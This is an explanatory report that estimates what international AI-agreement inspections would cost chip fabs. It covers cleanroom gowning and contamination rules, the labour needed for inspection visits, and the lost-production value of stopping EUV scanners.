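# What inspections would cost chip factories: cleanroom access, lost production and exposure of trade secrets

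## What inspectors would do inside a chip factory

Inspecting chip factories, known as fabs, is a proposed way to verify international agreements that would limit how states develop the most powerful artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Inspectors would check how many advanced chips each fab makes and of what kind. The proposal relies on the fact that training a leading AI model takes thousands of specialised chips, which very few plants can make. No such agreement exists, so the burden of inspections on fab operators can only be estimated. Inspectors would have to bring instruments into very clean rooms. They might interrupt machines that otherwise run day and night, and they could learn manufacturing secrets.

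### How a fab works

A fab makes chips on wafers, discs of silicon that in modern plants measure 300 millimetres across. The work takes place in a cleanroom, where airborne particles are kept below a stated limit because one particle can ruin the chip it lands on. Wafers travel between production machines, which the industry calls tools, in sealed carriers of 25, usually on an overhead rail.

Chipmakers build a chip layer by layer. For a typical layer, one tool deposits a thin film on the wafer and another coats it with a light-sensitive material called photoresist. A lithography machine called a scanner then projects a circuit pattern onto the resist. A developer washes part of the resist away, and an etching tool removes the film wherever the resist no longer covers it. Other tools implant atoms, polish the surface or measure the result. An advanced chip goes through this loop dozens of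 times, and the whole process can take more than a thousand steps and about three months. At each step, the tool follows a recipe, the stored settings and sequence for processing the wafer. Rival firms can buy much the same equipment, so recipes are a large part of what a chipmaker has to protect.

The pattern itself comes from a reticle, also called a mask, a plate that carries one layer of a chip design. The scanner sends light through the reticle or reflects light off it, shrinks the image, and prints it on one small field of the wafer after another. How fine the pattern can be depends on the wavelength of the light:

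half-pitch = k₁ × λ / NA

Here half-pitch is half the distance from one printed line to the next, λ is the wavelength, NA (numerical aperture) measures how wide a cone of light the optics can gather, and k₁ is a factor that cannot fall below 0.25 in a single exposure. The most capable deep ultraviolet (DUV) scanners work at 193 nanometres with an NA of 1.35, so their limit is about 36 nanometres. Most extreme ultraviolet (EUV) scanners work at 13.5 nanometres with an NA of 0.33, so their limit is about 10 nanometres. Advanced chips need patterns finer than DUV can print in one pass. Operators can still print them with DUV by splitting a layer over several exposures, but this takes more scanner time and adds chances of error. The Chinese manufacturer SMIC has made AI chips this way without any EUV machines. Even an EUV fab prints its coarser layers with DUV.

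Scanners are among the most expensive tools in the building, and operators plan the line to keep them busy. They are often the bottleneck tool, the tool type whose capacity limits the output of the whole fab. A tool's availability is the share of time it is fit to process wafers, and its utilization is the share of that available time it spends processing them. After a repair or other disturbance, a tool must pass a set of tests, called requalification, before it processes product again. An inspector who stops a scanner for an hour may therefore cause the operator to lose much more than an hour of production.

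### What the proposals ask for

The most detailed early list of measures comes from Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*. He imagines an agreement under which states report their advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. An operator could report the machines honestly but misreport their output. To counter this, Baker suggests putting instruments on the machines or their power systems, checking purchases of materials, and permanently monitoring the exits. An operator could also hide machines inside a declared fab, so he suggests searching the plant and comparing the building with its declared design to find secret rooms. Baker presents the scheme to show that methods from nuclear arms control could be adapted, and he says explicitly that it is not a policy suggestion.

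*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) adds some simpler checks. Inspectors who find EUV scanners at a site would know what class of chip it can make, and they could estimate its maximum output from the floor area or the number of lithography machines. They could also sample chips, perhaps midway through production, to check for any control circuits the agreement requires. Finding EUV scanners shows that a plant can print the finest patterns, but SMIC's example means that a plant without them may still be able to make AI chips, so inspectors would have to count DUV scanners too.

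Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) later drafted treaty language for monitoring fabs, in Article VI of *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. A technical body would coordinate monitoring from fabrication onwards, covering logic chips, high-bandwidth memory, testing, packaging and assembly. Production of AI chips would halt where tracking is not feasible or not yet in place, and the agreement's governing council could also cap total annual output. In their notes, Scher and colleagues argue that monitoring is manageable because most AI chips come from versions of a single process at the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, which probably only two or three plants support, and because one Dutch company, ASML, makes all EUV scanners. They leave the rules for how monitors would work inside a plant, and what they could look at, to an annex that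 has not been written.

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, come closer to describing a visit. Inspectors would use methods including cameras, employee interviews and inventory audits to check that a fab builds the agreed measures into its chips, has the capacity it claims, and does no unauthorized production or distribution. They rate the feasibility of this as high and the time to set it up as under a year, but they have low confidence in their ratings and assume political will on the scale of the American response to the attacks of 11 September 2001. A "high" rating means there are no major technological hurdles, so the measure could still be very expensive for the plant. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) also classes on-site inspection, including at fabs, as deployable now, but notes that it takes a lot of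 labour and cannot monitor a site continuously.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) concentrates on data centres. It treats manufacturing as the start of a chain of custody, in which a verifier would check the location and ownership of random samples of AI chips from the factory to their destruction. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals and lists only three as including fab inspections: those by Wasil and colleagues, Scher and Thiergart, and Harack and colleagues (2025). The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues requires monitoring of production sites but is not among the three, presumably because it does not specify the method.

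These proposals contain little about the burden on a fab's operator. Wasil and colleagues note that inspectors' access could be limited to protect trade secrets, but their example concerns AI training, not chipmaking. Scher and colleagues concede that their agreement would impose costs on industry and could leak sensitive information, but they don't estimate either for a fab. They mention a helpful precedent from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. The agency gives guidance on designing plants to make inspections easier and compliance cheaper. Koopmanschap and Barten leave legal and commercial frictions out of their analysis. Under Article VI, a fab that refused monitoring would have to stop making AI chips, so its operator might find even a costly inspection acceptable.

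Baker (2023) is the exception, with a rough calculation of what interruptions would cost. He assumes that a nuclear energy facility loses two days of production a year to inspections, and puts the cost at 0.002 percent of gross world product. His deliberately pessimistic figure for AI chips is 0.006 percent, but it covers interruptions at data centres. For fabs, he assumes that inspectors can verify output without interrupting production, for instance by monitoring what goes into and comes out of the machines, and he warns that costs could otherwise be much higher. Whether this assumption holds depends on what inspectors are trying to find out.

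### Four inspection tasks

These proposals would give inspectors four tasks, which require different levels of access to the plant. None of the proposals states for each task whether the inspector must enter the cleanroom, stop a tool or see process data, so the answers in the table are inferences from how the equipment works.

| Task | Enter the cleanroom? | Stop a tool? | See process data? |
|---|---|---|---|
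| Count and identify scanners | Yes, at least for a first walk-through | No | No |
| Confirm that a tool has not been moved or altered | Yes, to fit and check seals or cameras | Not to check location; yes to examine the inside | Not for location; software and configuration records for alterations |
| Check how much a tool has produced | Yes, to install and service instruments | Possibly, during installation | Yes: wafer counts, and the number of exposures each wafer needs |
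| Check what chips the fab makes | Not if staff bring samples out | No, though the fab may lose the sampled wafers | Yes: chip designs, and perhaps reticles |

The size of these tasks can be estimated for a hypothetical large fab that makes advanced logic chips and runs 20 EUV and 60 DUV scanners day and night. Any cost based on these figures will scale with the number of scanners and the hours they run.

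**Counting and identifying scanners** is the least intrusive task. An EUV scanner is about the size of a bus and hard to mistake for anything else, and an inspector can read its serial number while it runs. The laser that drives its light source normally stands on the floor below the cleanroom, so inspectors could cross-check the count by counting lasers there, without entering the cleanroom. ASML's delivery records would provide a second check. Ruling out undeclared scanners is harder, because inspectors would need to see every room large enough to hold one, not just the 80 places where the declared scanners stand. That includes rooms where the operator is trying out its next process.

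A scanner count also gives an inspector only a loose ceiling on production. Suppose each EUV scanner can make 150 wafer exposures an hour. Twenty of them, running nonstop for a 30-day month, would make 20 × 150 × 24 × 30 = 2.16 million exposures. If each wafer needs 20 EUV exposures, the ceiling is 108,000 wafers a month; if it needs 10, the ceiling is 216,000. The inspector therefore cannot calculate the ceiling without knowing how many exposures the process uses per wafer, unless the agreement sets a conventional figure. Even the lower ceiling would allow about 6.5 million of the largest AI chips a month before defects, at about 60 per wafer. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 20.2 million frontier AI chips in the world. A real fab falls well short of its ceiling and makes many other products, but an inspector could not confirm from a scanner count alone that it had kept to a cap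 on AI chips.

**Confirming that a tool has not been moved or altered** keeps the count valid between visits. Movement is easier to detect than alteration. Removing an EUV scanner takes a long time and fills many crates, so a camera or a seal across its floor mounting would probably reveal it. The 80 scanners in the example fab would need few seals and cameras by nuclear standards. Scher and colleagues quote IAEA figures of more than 23,000 seals and over 1,400 surveillance cameras. Inspectors could also watch the gates. One model is the 1987 treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union on intermediate-range missiles, which let inspectors weigh, and in some cases x-ray, vehicles leaving a former production site if they were big enough to carry a missile. However, fabs receive and send out large equipment all the time, and a gate monitor would have to tell the parts of a scanner from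 a pump on its way to repair.

An upgrade may raise a scanner's output without changing its exterior, so inspectors could miss it from the outside. Maintenance crews routinely open the service panels, so if inspectors sealed them, every repair would break a seal and require an explanation. To look inside, inspectors would have to stop the scanner, which would then need to be requalified. Baker also considers having inspectors examine chipmaking machines to verify that they build the required features into chips from the start. He suspects that this would be more technically difficult and more disruptive than checking the chips soon after production, and that it might raise stronger concerns about information security.

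**Checking how much a tool has produced** is necessary to enforce a production cap, and Baker's cost assumption depends on this task. A scanner logs every wafer it exposes, but the log also records the recipe and settings, which inspectors don't need for a count. A separate sensor where carriers dock could count wafers and record nothing else. Inspectors could fit it from outside the scanner, probably without stopping the machine, and then return only to service the sensor. A power meter could be placed even further from the process, but it would measure output less precisely because a scanner also draws power while it waits for wafers.

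None of these devices counts chips directly. Operators run test wafers, and they strip and expose a wafer again when the first attempt fails, so exposures overstate finished output. Counting at the exit avoids that problem, but wafers are easier to move unnoticed than missiles, which need a large vehicle. One person can lift a carrier of 25 wafers, which can hold about 1,500 large AI chips. Inspectors would probably want to compare the numbers of blank wafers bought, exposures made and finished wafers shipped. Scrapped wafers would have to account for the difference. Even these totals have commercial value, because they show how full the fab is and therefore how strong its owner's sales are.

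**Checking what chips the fab makes** need not involve entering the cleanroom, but it reveals more of what the operator and its customers know than any other part of an inspection. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) lists making only authorized designs as one example of a rule that fab inspections could verify. According to *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), a monitor could infer various performance characteristics of a chip from its design or from an independent teardown of the finished product. Scher and Thiergart propose that a small group of experts from each country review designs and test a few randomly chosen chips, under strong information security.

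How much a sample reveals depends on when inspectors take it. Scher and colleagues expect AI chips to be recognisable by their large high-bandwidth memory and their specialised circuits for multiplying matrices. Manufacturers add the memory during packaging, after the logic wafer is finished, so an inspector in the fab could recognise an AI chip only by its circuits. A wafer midway through production shows even less, because the fab builds the transistors first and most of the wiring later. The operator would probably scrap a half-finished wafer once it had left the controlled environment.

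The number of samples is easier to settle. Baker gives a formula that, for a single round of checks, comes to

n = log(1 − p) / log(1 − M/N)

where n is the number of items to examine, p is the desired chance of catching at least one violation, and M of the N items break the rules. If one wafer in a hundred carried a forbidden design, inspectors would need to examine 230 wafers for a 90 percent chance of finding one. At the example fab's ceiling of 108,000 wafers a month, that is about 0.2 percent of output, and the forbidden share would amount to some 65,000 large chips. The calculation assumes that the inspectors choose at random and that they recognise a forbidden chip whenever they see one. For the second of these they need a trusted reference design to compare it with, and at a fab like TSMC's that design belongs to a customer such as NVIDIA. The operator could not hand it over on its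 own authority.

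## Bringing people and instruments into a cleanroom

Most of the inspection tasks would take inspectors into the cleanroom at least once. Commercial fabs have no rules for treaty inspectors and rarely publish their rules for other visitors, but universities and public laboratories do publish theirs. Of these facilities, the most similar to a commercial fab is the Albany NanoTech Complex in New York State, where NY CREATES and its industrial partners work on 300-millimetre wafers. *Cleanroom Protocol Requirements* (NY CREATES, 2024) applies the same rules to employees, partners, subcontractors and guests.

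### From the gate to the tool

Safety training would probably be the longest delay for a new inspector. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs a shared cleanroom for researchers. Its *The CNST NanoFab Safety Manual* (2026) requires new users to score at least 90 percent on a 40-question online course, which they repeat every year. They also take a guided walk through the laboratory, which lasts about two hours and is normally held on Monday mornings. On that schedule, an untrained inspector who arrived on a Tuesday would wait six days. Inspectors could avoid this delay by training before their agency assigned them to a plant. They would then need only a briefing on the local alarms and exits when they arrived.

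After training, inspectors would leave their belongings outside. NIST gives users lockers for coats, notebooks and phones. NY CREATES lets people carry a phone on the outside of the suit but forbids them to use a personal phone for photographs or video. A clean phone therefore need not harm the wafers, and a fab that takes visitors' phones is probably protecting its secrets. Jewellery and cosmetics are a more direct hazard. UC Riverside's *Cleanroom Protocol* warns that tiny amounts of gold rubbed off jewellery can spoil a semiconductor, as can the sodium and potassium in body fluids. Caltech's *Clean Room Procedures* tells users to take off rings and watches, to wear as little make-up as possible, and not to smoke in the 45 minutes before they enter.

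Putting on cleanroom clothing, known as gowning, follows a fixed order. In the main Albany cleanrooms, people first run each shoe through a vacuum brush for five seconds and walk across a sticky mat. They clean their hands, put on gloves, and cover their hair and any beard. Then they sit on a bench that divides the dirty side of the room from the clean side, and swing each foot across as they cover the shoe. Next they put on the hood and one-piece suit. They check the suit for damage, put on safety glasses, and walk in slowly. At MIT.nano, the nanofabrication centre at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, people put on the hood, suit and boots from the head down, because the head generates the most particles and particles mostly fall. People undress in the opposite order. Some fabs add an air shower, a booth that blows filtered air over the suited person, but neither NY CREATES nor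 NIST includes one in its sequence.

Gowning takes practised staff a few minutes. Moschner's *Human source of contamination* describes tests by the German garment supplier Dastex in which people had eight minutes to change into full cleanroom clothing. Novices take longer, and Vanderbilt University's *Facility Tours* allows an extra 30 minutes when one or two visitors try on the suits. Half an hour is therefore a cautious allowance for a party of inspectors and escorts who also have equipment to clean.

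An inspector would probably have an escort at all times inside the cleanroom. The University of Oregon's *Cleanroom Guidelines and Lone Worker Policy* (2025) requires an escort for every visitor and bars visitors from operating equipment or handling chemicals. An inspector who only reads serial numbers could work within those limits. NIST keeps visitors out of its cleanroom and offers them a 30-minute tour past the windows instead. Inspectors might be able to count scanners through a window, but they could not read the serial numbers or look behind the machines.

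On the way out, people at Albany throw away their gloves, hairnets and shoe covers but can keep the same suit for up to a week. An inspector making several entries in one visit would not need a new suit each time.

### How clean the air has to be

Cleanroom classes set an upper limit on the number of particles in the air. The international standard is ISO 14644-1. ISO, which published the current edition of *Cleanrooms and associated controlled environments* in 2015, confirmed it in 2021. ASHRAE, an engineering society, gives the formula in *Clean Spaces*:

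C = 10^N × (0.1 / D)^2.08

C is the largest permitted number of particles per cubic metre, counting every particle of diameter D or larger. N is the class, and D is in micrometres, or thousandths of a millimetre. For class 5 and particles of at least 0.5 micrometres, the limit is

C = 10^5 × (0.1 / 0.5)^2.08 = 100,000 × 0.0352 ≈ 3,520

Each step up in class number allows ten times as many particles of a given size, so a lower class number means cleaner air. Within a class, doubling the particle diameter cuts the number of particles allowed by a factor of about 4.2.

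Many American cleanrooms still use an older federal standard based on particles per cubic foot. NY CREATES requires class 100 on the main floor of its newer cleanrooms, meaning at most 100 particles of 0.5 micrometres or larger per cubic foot. That is about 3,530 per cubic metre, almost exactly the limit for ISO class 5. The floor below needs to meet only class 1000, which allows ten times as many. NIST asks only for safety glasses, shoe covers, a hairnet, a mask and gloves in its own class 1000 areas. Inspectors who only counted EUV lasers on the lower floor might therefore not need a full suit.

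### What people shed

People are the main source of particles in a cleanroom, even when they wear the right clothing. Dastex put volunteers in a small test cabin supplied with filtered air and counted the particles of at least 0.5 micrometres that they shed while standing still or walking on the spot. The ten who wore a full suit with a hood, mask, gloves and knee-high overboots shed an average of 28,827 particles a minute while standing and 106,328 while walking. The same people shed about 35 million a minute when they walked in only the cotton tracksuits they had worn underneath, so the cleanroom clothing held back more than 99 percent.

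Moschner's figures are averages, and the volunteer who shed the most while walking in a full suit shed between six and seven times as much as the one who shed the least. Dastex also has an interest in showing that its products work, and other measurements of people in cleanroom clothing have been about ten times higher. *Particle and bacterial colony emissions from garments and humans in pharmaceutical cleanrooms* reports that two-piece garments released 2 to 3.5 times as many 0.5-micrometre particles as one-piece garments. An operator would therefore have good reason to insist that inspectors wear the fab's own suits.

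In one minute, an average walking person in Dastex's tests shed as many particles as the ISO limit allows in 30 cubic metres of class 5 air (106,328 / 3,520 ≈ 30). If the ceiling filters blow perfectly clean air downwards at 0.3 metres a second, each square metre of ceiling supplies 18 cubic metres of air a minute, so less than two square metres would dilute one person's particles to the limit. At ten times the shedding rate, it would take about 17 square metres. Either area is tiny compared with the floor of a large fab. The calculation assumes that the particles mix evenly with the air, but in practice they are more concentrated close to the body, so an inspector has reason to move slowly and keep some distance from any exposed wafer.

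### Why walking past a scanner differs from opening one

Wafers in a modern fab are seldom exposed to the air that people breathe. They travel in sealed carriers, which must keep out particles, oxygen, moisture, chemical vapours and static discharge, according to *Beginning-to-End Wafer Handling Solutions* (2018) by Entegris, which sells carriers. The carrier docks at a port on the tool and opens into an enclosure with its own clean air, called a minienvironment. NY CREATES keeps these enclosures at class 1, which allows a hundredth of the particles permitted in the surrounding room.

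The enclosures protect wafers well enough that the room can be much dirtier. *Keeping big wafers clean*, an undated article in Semiconductor Digest, describes research at Sematech, an industry consortium, in which wafers passed back and forth between carriers and ports in class 10,000 rooms. These rooms allow a hundred times as many particles as the main floor at Albany. Each pass added no more than 0.09 particles of 90 nanometres or larger per wafer, or about one particle in every eleven passes. The result does not show how many smaller particles get through, and the finest lines that most EUV scanners print are only about 10 nanometres wide.

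An inspector who walks past a scanner sheds particles into the room, outside the carriers and machine enclosures that protect the wafers. Opening a carrier exposes up to 25 wafers at once. Opening the scanner's enclosure puts every wafer processed afterward at risk until staff have cleaned and requalified the machine, and the lost production can cost far more than the visit. NY CREATES requires hoods and masks for anyone who opens a carrier, works in a minienvironment, handles a reticle or maintains a process chamber.

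Inspectors could count scanners and check external seals without opening equipment or handling wafers. Looking for hidden alterations inside a scanner would require opening it, and taking a wafer midway through production would require handling it. The fab's own staff could do this work while inspectors watched and chose what to open. This would reduce the risk of contamination, but inspectors would need a clear view to be sure that staff had not swapped the wafer.

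### Cameras, seals and measuring instruments

Instruments need their own admission procedure. NY CREATES admits only approved items, and staff wipe them down with a mixture of 10 percent isopropyl alcohol and 90 percent purified water. In two of the Albany cleanrooms, pure isopropyl alcohol can set off the ammonia and carbon monoxide sensors, and the alarm may force everyone to leave. Cleanroom tape covers the wheels of equipment. Cardboard, ordinary paper, pencils, wooden handles and flaking paint are banned. NY CREATES also bars personally owned computers and scans removable storage for viruses, so an inspector's laptop would probably need special approval or have to stay outside.

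Published protocols contain little about hazards other than particles, so the requirements below are inferred from how the equipment works. Each operator would have to supply the numerical limits for its own tools.

Some photoresists react with very small amounts of ammonia and related vapours, which pass through ordinary particle filters. Glues, plastics and fresh paint can give off other vapours that settle on wafers or optics. Static charge draws particles to a surface, and a discharge can damage the pattern on a reticle. NY CREATES lets nobody into its reticle area without protection against static. Vibration matters because a scanner has to position each wafer to within a few nanometres. Photoresist also responds to blue and ultraviolet light, so lithography areas have yellow lighting. Radio transmitters can disturb sensitive electronics, including the systems that track carriers.

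| Hazard | Camera | Seal | Measuring instrument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical vapours | Closed housing, with no fresh paint or glue | Mechanical fastening, or an adhesive the fab has tested | Case and cables made of materials the fab has tested |
| Static | Earthed housing | No plastic film that builds up charge as an inspector peels it off | Earthed, and kept away from reticles |
| Vibration | Attached to an existing support, without drilling | Little effect once in place | No pump or fan touching the scanner |
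| Stray light | No flash, and covered indicator lamps | No ultraviolet lamp to examine it near open wafers | No exposed lamp or laser near open wafers |
| Radio emissions | Wireless functions removed, with images stored or sent by cable | No radio tag unless the fab has tested it | Wireless functions removed, and emissions tested beforehand |

Most of these problems are easier to solve before a visit than during one. At Albany, staff planning maintenance on a tool that contains hazardous materials normally have to submit a form five days ahead. A similar wait would be acceptable for a sensor that will stay on a scanner for years, but it would defeat the purpose of a short-notice visit. To keep approved instruments clean between visits, inspectors could store them in a sealed cabinet inside the cleanroom. Because the operator controls the cleanroom, inspectors would have to examine the seal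 and test the instruments before each use.

If a fab insisted on supplying the camera, inspectors could ask its staff to photograph an object the inspectors had brought. This would show that the camera was recording the scene in front of it, but would not rule out later changes to the stored images.

### Outsiders who already enter fabs

Fabs already depend on engineers from equipment makers to install and repair tools. These engineers work much closer to the wafers than an inspector counting scanners would. NIST requires contractors who install or repair tools in its cleanroom to take safety training and tests similar to those for users. NY CREATES requires an escort at all times for both visitors and vendors in an older cleanroom that processes 200-millimetre wafers, according to *CNSE 200mm Cleanroom Access and Process Equipment Operation*.

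Safety inspectors also visit, and NIST has an outside expert inspect its facility every year. Large chip buyers, including carmakers, send auditors to check how a supplier makes and tests its products. These audits are harder to compare with an inspection agreement because their terms are in private contracts.

These visits show that outsiders can work in a cleanroom without making production impossible, and treaty inspectors could follow almost the same cleanliness rules as equipment engineers. The visits are weaker evidence that an operator would accept inspectors. An engineer comes at the operator's request, usually to get a machine working again, and has typically signed a confidentiality agreement. The operator can also turn away a contractor it does not trust, but it would have less freedom to refuse an inspector, who might arrive at short notice to look for a violation.

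### How much labour one visit takes

To estimate the labour for a visit, suppose that two inspectors check all 20 EUV and 60 DUV scanners in the example fab, with two of its employees as escorts. The four spend 10 minutes on each machine, including walking to it, reading the serial number and examining a seal. They work inside for at most three hours at a time, and each entry takes another 30 minutes for gowning.

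Time at the scanners: 80 × 10 minutes = 800 minutes, or 13.3 hours

Number of entries: 13.3 / 3 = 4.4, rounded up to 5

Gowning: 5 × 0.5 hours = 2.5 hours

Total: (13.3 + 2.5) × 4 people ≈ 63 person-hours

One team would need about two long working days, excluding training, travel, meal breaks and any paperwork after the visit. This estimate assumes that nobody stops a tool.

The total depends mostly on the time spent at each scanner. At 20 minutes per scanner, the party would need nine entries and about 125 person-hours. At 10 minutes per scanner, doubling the gowning time to an hour would raise the total only to about 73 person-hours. Checking a random sample of 20 scanners for 10 minutes each would take about 17 person-hours, but inspectors might miss a problem with one of the other 60.

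The operator would provide half of the 63 hours. At an assumed rate of $100 an hour, the escorts would cost about $3,200 per visit. Monthly visits would take about 380 escort hours a year, or roughly a fifth of one full-time job. This is a small expense for a plant with 80 scanners, so an operator who objected to such visits would more likely be worried about contamination, interruptions or trade secrets than about staff time.

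### Telling a real objection from a pretext

An operator could misuse cleanliness rules to keep inspectors waiting while staff removed evidence. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) faces the same risk, because factories that make medicines and medical devices also have cleanrooms. In *Circumstances that Constitute Delaying, Denying, Limiting, or Refusing a Drug or Device Inspection* (2024), the FDA accepts that a company may reasonably make inspectors wait until they have followed its documented gowning procedure. It does not accept a company keeping them out of a working area until a later date without a reasonable explanation. Under American law, an unreasonable delay can make the factory's products "adulterated". The FDA's guidance is not binding, but its distinction would suit a fab, because a genuine gowning rule delays inspectors only until they have complied with it.

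Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) work under a similar principle. The OPCW's *Procedures Concerning the Implementation of Safety Requirements for Activities of Inspectors* (1997) requires them to obey a site's safety rules, including those that protect "controlled environments". The inspected state should explain the local rules in advance where practicable. If a site's rule is at least as strict as the OPCW's own, the state must either provide what inspectors need to meet it or waive it. Under the same rule, a fab operator who required an unusual suit would have to have one ready in the inspector's size or waive the requirement.

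A weakness of this procedure is that when the two sides disagree about how to interpret a safety rule, the inspection does not proceed until the state agrees. The state must still give access, but inspectors may be waiting outside in the meantime.

To judge an objection, inspectors could ask for the written rule and its date, then check whether the fab applied the same rule to the last equipment engineer who entered. They could also ask how the contamination would reach a wafer. NY CREATES measures particles in each cleanroom area at least once a week, always at the same places, and posts the results. If an operator closed a bay because of contamination, inspectors could ask for a new measurement on the spot. A high reading would support the operator, but if the reading was normal and every wafer carrier was closed, the operator would need a different reason to keep out a few people in cleanroom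 suits.

An operator may cite contamination to keep a camera out when its real concern is what the pictures would show. NY CREATES allows photography with a dedicated work camera and a permit, so cameras can be compatible with cleanrooms. Inspectors could offer to use a camera that the fab had cleaned and approved. If the operator still refused, its objection would probably be about secrecy rather than contamination.

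Emergencies are harder to judge. Inspectors should not enter during a gas alarm, even if they suspect that the operator staged it. How much the delay matters depends on what they came to check. Nobody could remove an EUV scanner during an hour-long evacuation, so inspectors counting scanners could wait and then compare the machines and seals with their records. But one person could carry out a box of wafers in minutes, so inspectors checking wafers would need to watch the exits during the alarm or already have cameras there.

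## Calculating the cost of interrupting a tool

The estimate of $3,200 for escorts on each visit assumes that nobody stops a machine. If inspectors stopped a scanner, one hour of its lost production could be worth more than 40 times that amount. The loss depends on which tool stops, how busy the fab is, and how long staff need to bring the tool back into production.

### The basic formula

The operator cannot just count the wafers that would have gone through the scanner during the stop, because each wafer goes through EUV scanners many times before it is finished. The first step converts lost exposures into finished wafers:

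finished wafers lost = hours stopped × exposures per hour / exposures per finished wafer

Both exposure figures must refer to the same type of tool. The second step turns wafers into money:

loss = finished wafers lost × contribution margin per wafer × share of output that the fab cannot recover + value of scrapped wafers + direct cost of requalification

The contribution margin is the sale price minus the costs the operator avoids by not making the wafer, such as blank silicon and chemicals. The hours stopped run from the last product wafer before the stop to the first one after it, so they include requalification time. The last term covers only the direct costs of the requalification tests, mainly test wafers and engineers' time.

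Suppose an EUV scanner makes 160 exposures an hour, each wafer needs 20 EUV exposures, and a finished wafer sells for $17,000. If EUV scanners are the bottleneck, an hour's stop at one of them costs:

160 / 20 = 8 finished wafers

8 × $17,000 = $136,000 of revenue

The fab has lost enough EUV capacity to make eight wafers, and if it has none to spare, it will eventually ship eight fewer. The wafers waiting at the scanner will still be finished, but later.

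The formula counts only the operator's loss, and a customer may lose much more. If a wafer yields 40 good AI chips and their designer sells each for $30,000, eight missing wafers represent $9.6 million of the designer's sales, though a shortage of memory or packaging might have delayed those sales anyway. An agreement that compensated only fabs would leave their customers with this larger loss.

### Why revenue overstates the operator's loss

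The $136,000 figure is too high because the operator spends less when it makes fewer wafers and may be able to make up some of the lost output later.

TSMC's accounts give a rough idea of the savings. TSMC (2026) reported a gross margin of 67.7 percent for the second quarter of 2026, and Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Q3 net profit hits new quarterly high* (2026) puts the third-quarter margin at 66.4 percent. Gross margin is the share of revenue left after production costs, which include depreciation, the yearly charge for buildings and machines already bought. TSMC bears this charge whether or not a scanner is running, so its contribution margin must be higher than its gross margin, but below 100 percent because every wafer uses materials. The calculations below assume 80 percent, which reduces the hourly loss from $136,000 to about $109,000. TSMC's published margins cover the whole company, so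 a particular fab's margin could differ.

The share of output that the fab cannot recover is harder to estimate. A fab with spare capacity can catch up within days and lose almost nothing. A busy fab has fewer options, but it can postpone experimental wafers, reschedule maintenance or run some layers on another scanner. If it recovers half of the lost output, its loss falls to about $54,000 an hour.

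Leading-edge fabs were very busy in 2026. TechNode's *TSMC 3nm capacity still tight, prices seen rising 15% in second half* (2026) reported that TSMC could not meet demand even after raising capacity for one of its newest processes to between 160,000 and 175,000 wafers a month. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, quotes TSMC's chief executive, C. C. Wei, naming his company's wafer supply as the bottleneck in the growth of AI computing. Under these conditions, the unrecovered share could be close to one for months. Even then, customers who cannot get wafers elsewhere may wait, in which case the operator's revenue is delayed rather than lost.

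### Where the $17,000 comes from, and what to use instead

The wafer price in the example dates from 2020 or earlier. Edwards' *Semiconductor Fab recovers more than 1,400 hours of process tool time*, a marketing page from a maker of vacuum pumps, gives $17,000 as the value of one leading-edge wafer. Its footnote credits a 2020 report, *AI Chips*, by Saif Khan and Alexander Mann of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University.

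Khan and Mann built a cost model without a TSMC price list. CSET's *Analysts believe that a single TSMC 5nm wafer costs $17,000* gives the results: $16,988 for a wafer made on TSMC's 5-nanometre process and $9,346 for the older 7-nanometre process. These names label generations of technology and no longer match any measurement on the chip. Jones (2020), in *Leading Edge Foundry Wafer Prices*, points out that the model starts from TSMC's financial results for 2004 to 2018. Jones runs a company that sells its own cost models, so he was assessing a competitor's estimate.

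The number is still close to recent estimates for the process it described. The research institute Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its data on AI chip components uses a median of $17,500 for a 5-nanometre wafer in 2024 and 2025. For a 3-nanometre wafer it uses $20,000, with a range from $17,000 to $22,000. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC's 2nm process will reportedly get another price hike* gives lower prices of about $15,000 for a 5-nanometre wafer and about $18,500 for a 3-nanometre wafer, and more than $30,000 for a 2-nanometre wafer. According to the article, its information is unofficial and customers pay different prices.

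Wafer prices are also rising. The increase in TechNode's headline would raise the price of a 3-nanometre wafer from $20,000 to $23,000, and TechSpot's *Wafer prices may climb up to 20% next year* (2026) reports that Taiwanese chip designers have begun to receive notices of further increases. The updated calculation uses $20,000, which is reasonable for 2025 but probably low for late 2026.

Scanners have become faster too. According to ASML's *Strategic report* for 2025, the NXE:3800E now ships rated at 220 wafers an hour, 37 percent more than the NXE:3600D, so the 160 in the example is the older model's speed. In the same report, ASML's chief executive gives the new speed as 230.

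| | Simple example | Updated example |
|---|---|---|
| EUV exposures per hour | 160 | 220 |
| EUV exposures per finished wafer (assumed) | 20 | 20 |
| Revenue per wafer | $17,000 | $20,000 |
| Finished wafers lost per hour | 8 | 11 |
| Revenue lost per hour | $136,000 | $220,000 |
| Contribution margin lost, at 80 percent | $108,800 | $176,000 |
| Loss if the fab recovers half the output | $54,400 | $88,000 |

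The number of exposures per wafer is an assumption, because chipmakers keep it secret, and it changes the result as much as any other input. At 10 exposures per wafer, every loss in the table would double. The loss could be larger with ASML's newest scanners, which have an NA of 0.55 and print finer patterns. The EXE:5200B makes 175 exposures an hour, and ASML expects machines of this family to start supporting high-volume production in 2027. A fab might use them for only a few layers. If each wafer needed five such exposures and these scanners were the bottleneck, stopping one for an hour would mean losing 175 / 5 = 35 finished wafers.

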